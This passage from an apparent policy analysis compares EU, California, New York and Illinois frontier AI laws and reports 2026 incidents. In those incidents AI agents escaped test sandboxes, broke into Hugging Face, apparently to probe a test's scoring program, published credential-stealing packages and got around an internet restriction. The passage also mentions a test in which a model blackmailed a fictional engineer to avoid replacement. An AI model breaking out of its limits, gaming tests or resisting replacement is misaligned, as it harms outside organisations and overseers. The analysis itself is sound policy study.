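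The chapter requires disclosure and incident reporting, and it lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model that is on the EU market. It does not require a licence. It is less clear on outside audits. CSIS finds no mandatory third-party evaluation in the Act's text, but Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She may have been thinking of the code of practice, which calls for outside evaluators in many cases.

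### Did a bill in motion make up for thin evidence?

In December 2023 there was little evidence that frontier models were dangerous. None had caused large-scale harm, and government testing had barely started. American and British politicians heard the same expert warnings but didn't pass a law, so the evidence can't explain why the EU passed one.

An obvious difference is that the EU already had a bill on its way to adoption, and advocates could add their proposal to it. They did not have to find a place on the agenda, a responsible committee and a majority for a new law. Kefauver's drug bill gave the rule on proof of effectiveness a similar advantage in 1962.

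Including the model rules in the AI Act also made them harder to reject. A government that disliked a separate bill on models could have quietly let it fail. By December 2023, refusing the model rules might have meant losing the whole Act, which had taken more than two and a half years of work and which the same governments wanted for other reasons. A large bill also gives negotiators more to trade. Many governments cared a great deal about letting the police use facial recognition, another major dispute in the December talks, though it is hard to prove that anyone traded concessions between the two issues.

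Still, the bill could easily have passed without the chapter, as France, Germany and Italy were asking. An amendment to a bill already advancing through the legislature needs someone with bargaining power to insist on it, and Parliament did.

The duties required less proof than a ban would have. Most of them require developers to look for dangers and report what they find, which is reasonable to ask before anyone has confirmed the danger. A defender of the weakest-factor model could argue, as with the ozone treaty, that the rules were only partial because the evidence was incomplete.

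Negotiators also left the hardest decisions to the code of practice, which its drafters finished 19 months after the deal. Article 55 states the duties in a few lines and doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is acceptable. Letting legislators adopt an unfinished solution was one way the bill in motion made up for thin evidence. In Øvald's terms, the chapter was somewhere between a commitment and a complete proposal, though unlike Labour's manifesto promise in Britain, it had legal force.

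### Other explanations

The EU institutions' own interests help explain why the Commission ended up enforcing the chapter, but not why the chapter appeared when it did. The chapter gave the Commission a new office with direct powers over some of the world's largest technology companies, and Parliament could take credit for the first comprehensive AI law. But the Commission had much the same interest in new powers in 2021, when it left general-purpose models out.

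The European elections of June 2024 set a deadline. Parliament would stop passing laws in the spring, translators and lawyers needed weeks to prepare the text, and the next Parliament might have had other priorities. The deadline explains well why negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, but it doesn't explain the deal's contents well, because negotiators who are short of time can also drop the most disputed chapter.

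Weak domestic industry is a stronger candidate explanation. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains that the rules apply to American companies that want to operate in the EU market. Since nearly all the leading developers were American, the heaviest duties would put little burden on European companies. The November dispute fits this explanation, because the countries that resisted had AI companies to protect, and they relented once the threshold spared those companies. Britain is a partial counterexample. It also had few domestically owned developers to protect, since Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and it still passed no law. A weak industry may have removed an obstacle in Brussels, but passing a law also required someone to push for it.

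The existing bill and the weakness of Europe's AI industry probably combined to help the rules pass. Without the bill, legislators would have had little time to draft rules from scratch before the elections. If several large European developers had been above the threshold, the three governments would have had more reason to seek a fourth government's support.

### Enforcement, and a delay for the original law

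Independent experts completed the code of practice on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The Commission adopted guidelines on the scope of the duties on 18 July (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have longer to comply for models already on the market.

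The Commission could not enforce these rules during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

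Meanwhile the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the part of the Act that the Commission had cared about most in 2021. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed these rules until 2 December 2027 for most systems. The new date is 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Industry had complained about the burden, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. Because of the delay, the rules for general-purpose models, which were added to the bill late, came into force before most of the Act.

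By 2026 European leaders were much more worried about competitiveness than they had been in 2023, but changing the Act required votes in both Parliament and the Council. The two bodies delayed the high-risk rules but did not repeal them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

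More pointed questions followed in the autumn, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies another list of questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* in Diário de Notícias.

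The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

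### Was the Hugging Face break-in a "serious incident"?

The reporting duty applies only to serious incidents, and legislators wrote that definition before they added the chapter on models. It covers an event that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
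- serious harm to property or the environment.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Maarten Herbosch concludes in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that the Act's definition of a serious incident, read literally, does not cover the break-in. Nobody died, EU law does not treat Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, and no serious breach of fundamental rights is on the public record. The definition also includes harm to property, but in this part of the Act "property" appears to mean physical objects.

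The Commission reads it more broadly. Its 2025 guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment. Herbosch infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The code of practice also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches to which their model contributed. Herbosch's case is persuasive, because a regulator can't supervise the models behind such attacks if it never hears about them, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

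It is also disputed whether the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says that the Act regulates products placed on the market, so applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions. The Commission told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. But an unnamed Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Under that reading, the rules would do little to prevent an escape, because they would apply only after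 it.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. Much of the attack came from an internal model that the company did not intend to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, during the incident. Herbosch thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident within the Act. It would be less clear whether the Act covered an attack by internal models alone.

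In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not report the incident. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, also noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Attempted credential theft by a model looks like the sort of event the reporting duty is meant to cover on the Commission's reading, but the literal reading did not require OpenAI to report it.

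The Commission may have a case even if the incidents don't meet the definition of a serious incident. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk, which is a separate duty. The Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption.

Virkkunen said in November that the companies had sent incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that developers did not always know what their agents were doing. A legal duty to report therefore provides limited scientific verification. But it gives the AI Office a right to demand answers, which the British institute lacks.

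### The four factors in December 2023

| Factor | European Union, December 2023 |
|---|---|
| Scientific verification | Weak: expert warnings and forecasts, no large-scale harm from a frontier model, and government testing only just beginning |
| Public concern | Wide awareness of ChatGPT and some worry, but AI ranked far below issues such as migration and the war in Ukraine |
| Available solution | A nearly complete AI bill with a short chapter on general-purpose models; a computing threshold and enforceable duties, with most of the detail left to a later code |
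| Political receptivity | Divided but sufficient: Parliament insisted on binding duties, while France, Germany and Italy opposed them in November and accepted a lighter version in December |

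## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, two months after European negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models. His bill proposed stricter rules than theirs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill from Wiener.

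The two bills had the same author and went to the same governor, and Democrats held large majorities in both chambers each time. But the text, the evidence and federal policy all changed in the twelve months between the two decisions, so comparing them can't isolate a single cause.

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, along with some expensive adaptations of such models. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to:

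- be able to shut the model down completely, before starting to train it;
- write a safety and security protocol and show the full version to the state's attorney general;
- keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm";
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the attorney general.

Critical harms included mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model, and created a state board to approve updates to the definition of such models. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's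 *SB 53* (2025). The maximum for a first offence would have been about $10 million even for the cheapest covered model.

SB 1047's duties went well beyond the European Union's. CSIS reports that European legislators never considered a mandatory shutdown power or duties on computing companies. Experts told its researchers that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

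Wiener had already made concessions. An earlier version created a new division of the state government to oversee developers and required them to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The final text dropped both provisions, but it moved the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

SB 1047's backers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which responded to the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Yoshua Bengio also publicly supported the bill. OpenAI and many people in Silicon Valley opposed it, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024).

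The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry. Overriding a governor's veto in California requires two thirds of the members of each chamber, which is 54 votes in the Assembly. The bill had received six fewer, so its supporters could not count on overriding a veto by Newsom.

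Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave three main reasons. He said a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

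Although Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill, he wrote in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act. The same day, he announced that leading researchers would help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

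### A lighter bill a year later

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't set a standard for the framework, so each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds.

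| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Dropped** | | |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | None |
| Ban on releasing a model | If it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; developers disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| Duties on computing clusters | Checks on customers | None |
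| State board | Approved updates to the law's scope | None; a state department recommends updates |
| **Kept, often in weaker form** | | |
| Safety plan | Protocol, with a redacted version for the public | Published framework, for large developers only |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
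| Penalties | Up to 10 or 30 per cent of the cost of training computation | Up to $1 million |
| Public computing cluster for research | Planned | Planned |
| **Added** | | |
| Report on each new model | None | Published at or before release |
| Risks from a developer's internal use of its models | No separate report | Regular confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | No specific ban | Banned, except for reasonable statements in good faith |

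Legislators were still weakening the bill in its last weeks. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, changes made to meet opponents' concerns included dropping a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, far below the European Union's 3 per cent.

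Another amendment narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. A developer must report the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report catastrophic harm. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the developer must report this if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

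Supporters of the bill included unions, civil society groups and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Two business associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Three other associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. The committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after the latest changes.

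The Senate gave SB 53 final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Sources differ on the Assembly vote the day before. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 members in favour, while the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) gives 45 to 7 without a roll call, which may be an early count. The Senate's earlier vote of 37 to 0 in May is weak evidence of support for the final text, because the main transparency duties came from an expert report published in June. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

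### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Newsom's published objections to SB 1047 in 2024 do not explain why he signed SB 53, because they could also have justified vetoing it. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and puts most of its duties only on companies with high revenue. SB 53 also applies regardless of how customers use a model.

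His supporters could reply that a disclosure law is less likely to create a false sense of security, because it is meant only to provide information. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's scope every year. The recommendations are not binding, however, and legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. The bills differ most clearly in how much they require of developers.

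The report that Newsom commissioned after the veto made SB 53 easier for him to accept, because it would have been awkward to reject a bill based on expert advice he had requested. Three prominent academics led the report, and legislators presented the bill as a way to carry out its recommendations. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) credited the report and quoted its leaders' praise for the law.

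But legislators followed the report selectively. In an earlier analysis of *SB 53*, the Assembly committee explained that it was adding yearly outside audits on the experts' advice, starting only in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the audits by September, siding with industry, which favoured a less strict rule than the experts did. The report therefore probably mattered more for the authority it gave the bill than for the details of its advice.

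Softer opposition from industry is harder to treat as a separate cause, because legislators had weakened the bill partly to reduce that opposition. Anthropic's support did let Wiener point to a leading developer willing to accept binding duties. Leicht observes that critics of SB 1047 kept fighting it despite large concessions, which suggests that small changes to that bill might not have been enough.

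Federal policy changed as well. At the time of the veto, Biden's executive order was still in force, and Newsom's message mentioned guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. By September 2025, Trump had revoked the order, and Congress had considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The governor's office said SB 53 filled the gap left by federal inaction. That gap gave Newsom a good reason to sign some law, but it can't explain why he accepted this particular text, because Congress had not passed a frontier AI law in 2024 either, and he had already said that California might need to act alone.

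The available solution changed more than any other factor. Newsom's objections in 2024 were mostly to that particular bill, since he signed a different one a year later. He had already endorsed binding rules in his veto message, so his receptivity to them rose less than the change from veto to signature suggests.

The other factors changed less. By 2025 the Assembly committee could cite more laboratory evidence, such as a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The committee acknowledged that these results came from research settings and that experts disagreed considerably about the risk of AI escaping human control. There is also no clear sign that public concern grew. The expert report relied on a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, in which 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent were optimistic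 or excited. That survey is too early to explain a change between 2024 and 2025.

### How much evidence a rule needs

Newsom's demand for empirical evidence reflected a wider dispute among AI researchers. Five days before the veto, 17 academics, including Bommasani and Arora, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard, because a major law based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

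They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools. If a chatbot gives someone toxin-making instructions that a search engine would have found just as easily, restricting the chatbot achieves little. They also pointed out that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act. This criticism also applies to SB 1047 and SB 53, since both copied the figure in the order.

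Bommasani and colleagues also proposed that researchers and officials agree in advance on a response to each capability or harm that might appear. People who disagree about whether AI will soon be able to carry out major cyberattacks might still agree on what a government should do if it can. Legislators would then have a proposal ready once there was evidence, but they would still need a way to get it.

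In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, prepared for Newsom, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use a broader idea of evidence that includes forecasts, simulations, tests that try to make a model misbehave, and the history of other industries. They reason that medicine can often wait for randomised trials, but the science of evaluating AI is too immature to offer anything comparable. They take no position on any bill and recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information and outsiders can check it.

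The main objection to waiting for evidence is that some rules are meant to produce that evidence. Developers know more than anyone about what their models can do and how they tested them. If legislators refuse to require disclosure until outsiders prove a danger, they are asking for proof that perhaps only the companies have. The California report compares this with the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. Tobacco companies also used inconclusive studies to argue against regulation, so a demand for more evidence can be used to delay a rule indefinitely.

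The two sides are closer than they appear. The Path statement recommended more transparency, a possible registry of capable models and a system for reporting harms. It applies its high standard only to highly committal policies, so the dispute is about which duties qualify. Publishing a safety plan costs little, and a legislature can easily repeal the duty if it proves useless, whereas a ban on releasing a model could cost its developer billions of dollars in lost sales.

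SB 1047 included both kinds of duty. The ban applied only to a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so the bill's defenders could fairly say that it depended on evidence too. For a harmless model, the developer would have had to pay only for the assessment, the audit and the other precautions. But there was no accepted test for unreasonable risk, so a developer would have had to make that judgement alone and face large penalties if it was wrong.

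Waiting for strong evidence also carries risk. The Assembly committee quoted the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Bengio, on this "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove unnecessary, but if capabilities jump suddenly, a government that waited may have no time to respond. Requiring strong evidence therefore makes unnecessary rules less likely but increases the risk of acting too late. That is a reasonable choice when the potential harm is small or reversible, but a much worse one when the harm is large and irreversible.

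Disclosure also produces weaker evidence than its supporters sometimes suggest. Under SB 53, developers can remove trade secrets and security details from their published documents. Their summaries of risks from internal use are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027. Without audits, most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, although the ban on false statements and whistleblower protections provide some check on it.

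An outside audit does more to solve the problem because it produces independent evidence without blocking the release of a model. But audits are expensive and require access to company secrets, which helps explain why legislators in several states repeatedly added them to bills and then removed them.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature approved SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, the same month Trump ordered a federal task force to challenge state AI laws. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later change it through a "chapter amendment". The legislature changed the RAISE Act this way, and the final text is much closer to California's law than the original was.

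An earlier version covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations at a cost of $100 million, as well as cheaper "distilled" models, which developers train to imitate a larger one. CSIS thinks legislators were probably responding to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and that was reportedly cheap to train. The final version removed distilled models and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold.

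Early versions of New York's law also required yearly outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but neither provision survived. CSIS says the audit requirement met fierce opposition. Legislators broadened the law in other respects by adding the risk of losing control over a model and lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as catastrophic from 100 to 50, as California had done. The law also kept a 72-hour deadline for most incident reports, compared with 15 days in California. It takes effect in January 2027.

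California's SB 53 probably helped supporters in New York, because Hochul could sign a law with requirements similar to those the largest companies already had to prepare for. But it also gave opponents an alternative to the stricter bill. Companies covered by SB 53 could reasonably ask New York for the same rules, which made any additional duty look like an unnecessary difference between states.

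### Outside audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires annual outside audits from 2028. It otherwise resembles California's SB 53, with the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents and the same threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Legislators passed SB 315 before the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in can't explain why it passed. Other events may have helped. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House briefly considered a form of government review before release. The 2028 start date also gave companies and auditors time to prepare, though a long delay isn't always enough to win over opponents, as the removal of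 California's 2030 audits shows.

The California report noted in June 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills with published safety protocols and annual outside audits, so Illinois did not get the idea of audits from California's law. Illinois kept the audit requirement, while California and New York dropped it under pressure.

By September 2026, California's legislature had passed two more bills, both about AI auditors, and was sending them to Newsom. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency.

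As OpenAI describes them, neither bill would by itself require a frontier developer to undergo an audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* analyses an earlier version of that bill, which applied only to audits that another state law required. From January 2027, auditors would have had to enrol with a state agency before conducting such an audit. The state would also have kept any reports about an auditor's conduct until ten years after their enrolment ended.

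The bills would still make an audit requirement easier to pass later. Legislators delayed and then dropped audits in 2025, when there were few qualified auditors. If California approves assessors and sets rules for them, opponents will find it harder to argue that nobody can do the work. A future bill could then require audits without also having to establish who can perform them. The Illinois audits due from 2028 would give assessors a reason to enter the market before California required audits.

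### Did each law make the next one easier?

The similarity between the laws suggests that each one made the next easier to pass. After California acted, legislators elsewhere could copy definitions that lawyers had already examined, and developers could use much of the same paperwork in several states. Advocates could also point to a working law when opponents said regulation would drive companies away. CSIS found that key state lawmakers coordinated their efforts.

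However, similar laws can have a common cause. CSIS attributes the resemblance to "coevolution", meaning that the same companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in debates in several places at once. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was a lead writer of the California report and also vice-chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice. Most of the new duties also resemble what leading developers had already begun to do voluntarily. New York's legislature passed its bill before California's SB 53 had reached its final form, so the California law could have influenced the signature and the amendments but not that vote.

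In June 2026, similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still at earlier stages, and the existing laws did not guarantee that they would pass. Michigan's included mandatory outside audits, which CSIS thought legislators might weaken or remove, as other states had done.

The clearest effect was on the minimum requirements that states could agree on. By mid-2026, a published safety framework and some form of incident reporting were familiar requirements, and legislators could debate whether to add more. Audits in Illinois are evidence that states could still go beyond this minimum. In New York, though, the effect was partly the opposite, since the final law dropped duties that the California law lacked.

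States that copy another state's law also copy its weaknesses. The California and New York laws both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that dates from 2023. According to CSIS, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2026, only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 exceeded it. About fifteen more models fell between that threshold and the EU's, which is 10²⁵. These are outside estimates and may miss some models, but they suggest that the states' threshold could exclude several of the most capable systems. California's annual review of its definitions, which begins in 2027, is the obvious opportunity to fix this, but the legislature would have to pass any change.

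### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported several state bills two years later. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for the company on 9 September 2026 that it had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 and now endorsed SB 813, AB 1405 and two other California bills. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

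The claim that OpenAI supported SB 53 deserves some caution. The Assembly committee's analysis of September 2025, written about two weeks before Newsom signed the bill, named Anthropic as the only developer in favour. OpenAI may have expressed its support later or less formally. A company's support after a bill has become law helps its authors much less than support during the negotiations.

OpenAI's endorsements of SB 813 and AB 1405 also came after both bills had passed the legislature, when it could influence only Newsom's decision. The bills regulate assessors and auditors and add little direct burden on developers. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. A company with that preference can support state laws partly in the hope that Congress will replace them with a single national standard.

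OpenAI's support for audits is harder to dismiss. SB 315 requires them, and Lehane said the company also backed independent audits in the Massachusetts bill. SB 1047 also included annual audits. The bills differ greatly in other ways, so this does not prove that OpenAI reversed its view on audits. But the company was willing to support one of the more demanding duties in a law without a shutdown requirement or a ban on release.

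If Lehane is right that better models changed the company's mind, scientific verification can raise political receptivity, at least among firms with influence over legislators. This is plausible, but by September OpenAI had other reasons to want rules. Its agents had broken into another company's systems two months earlier, politicians were paying more attention, and several states had already passed laws. OpenAI's public statements are not enough to tell these motives apart. They do show that a developer's opposition to one bill does not reliably predict its position on the next, particularly when both the text and the circumstances have changed.

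### The four factors for SB 1047 and SB 53

| Factor | SB 1047, September 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific verification | Limited: expert warnings and early tests, with open disagreement among researchers about which risks deserved priority | Somewhat stronger: more laboratory evidence and an international expert review, but continuing disagreement about the most severe risks |
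| Public concern | Divided: a 2023 survey found slightly more worry than optimism among Californians, with no sign that AI was a leading priority | No clear change |
| Available solution | A complete text that both chambers had passed, but with duties that the governor and much of the industry rejected | A complete and much lighter text, based partly on the governor's own expert report and acceptable to at least one leading developer |
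| Political receptivity | Majorities in both chambers, but too few Assembly votes to override a veto; a governor open to binding rules but opposed to this bill | Favourable: large majorities and a governor who wanted a law to fill the federal gap, despite continued opposition from some business groups |

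## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and public concern

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in 2026, and another incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois had passed their frontier AI laws before the Hugging Face break-in.

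The break-ins were focusing events in Birkland's sense, and politicians, regulators and people who work in AI reacted to them. A reaction among the American public is much harder to find. Most Americans were worried about AI long before July, and by the November elections their anger was mostly about data centres.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later, on 20 July, that the agents in its test had probably carried it out, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

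Two outside groups, METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, published reviews on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers.

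The attack is unusually well confirmed for an AI incident. The victim reported it first, the developer admitted responsibility, and outsiders examined the agents' behaviour. But METR described its own investigation as brief, and the reviews came almost six weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, which is longer than most news stories hold attention.

### Slower disclosures

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests dated back to April, so the earliest case went undisclosed for at least three months. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case.

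OpenAI's agents had also flooded the RubyGems registry in May, and the company did not report the incident to the European AI Office. In September the Associated Press (AP) reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites during the summer. On 20 September an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run and soon afterwards paused most work with its most capable models.

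The delays in disclosure seem to have depended partly on who controlled the announcement. Hugging Face went public three days after the attack ended, while Anthropic took months to disclose its earliest case. Some of Anthropic's delay may be innocent, since a company can't disclose a break-in it hasn't noticed. But unnoticed break-ins are also worrying, because the developer is often the only organisation with records of what its agents did.

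### What outsiders confirmed and what people inferred

By the end of September, nobody could reasonably doubt that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope in real computer systems. This had happened at more than one company, and in the Hugging Face case hundreds of agents had worked together.

Many people also concluded that more capable agents might cause a catastrophe. To do so, agents would have to attempt something that would harm people on a very large scale, and succeed despite people's efforts to stop them. The break-ins demonstrated neither, but they make the first easier to imagine because agents attacked a real company without being instructed to.

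METR's finding about the scoring program supports two opposite readings. A sceptic could say the agents were cheating in an exam, a familiar fault in software trained to maximise a score. A worried reader could reply that the agents' purpose matters little to whoever owns the computers, and that it is alarming if such a trivial goal is enough to start an attack.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, described this difficulty after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, behaved erratically in 2023. He wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing very bad happens in a warning shot, so people can disagree about whether an incident was a warning or a minor bug.

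A sceptic could also blame the people who set up the tests, since Anthropic's cases came from faulty environments. The obvious remedy would be to build better ones. This explanation became less convincing on 20 September, because OpenAI had tightened its controls over the summer and an agent still got around one of them. However, the agent only consulted a chatbot, which is far from catastrophic.

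### Warnings from inside the companies

The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* made the employees' case, and by August more than a thousand people at frontier developers had helped persuade politicians that the July break-in was serious. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity in the company had vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he believed his warning, but not that the warning is correct.

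On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems were starting to improve their own successors across the industry, and proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators who would work inside the companies;
- coordination among developers on the pace of progress;
- cooperation between governments worldwide.

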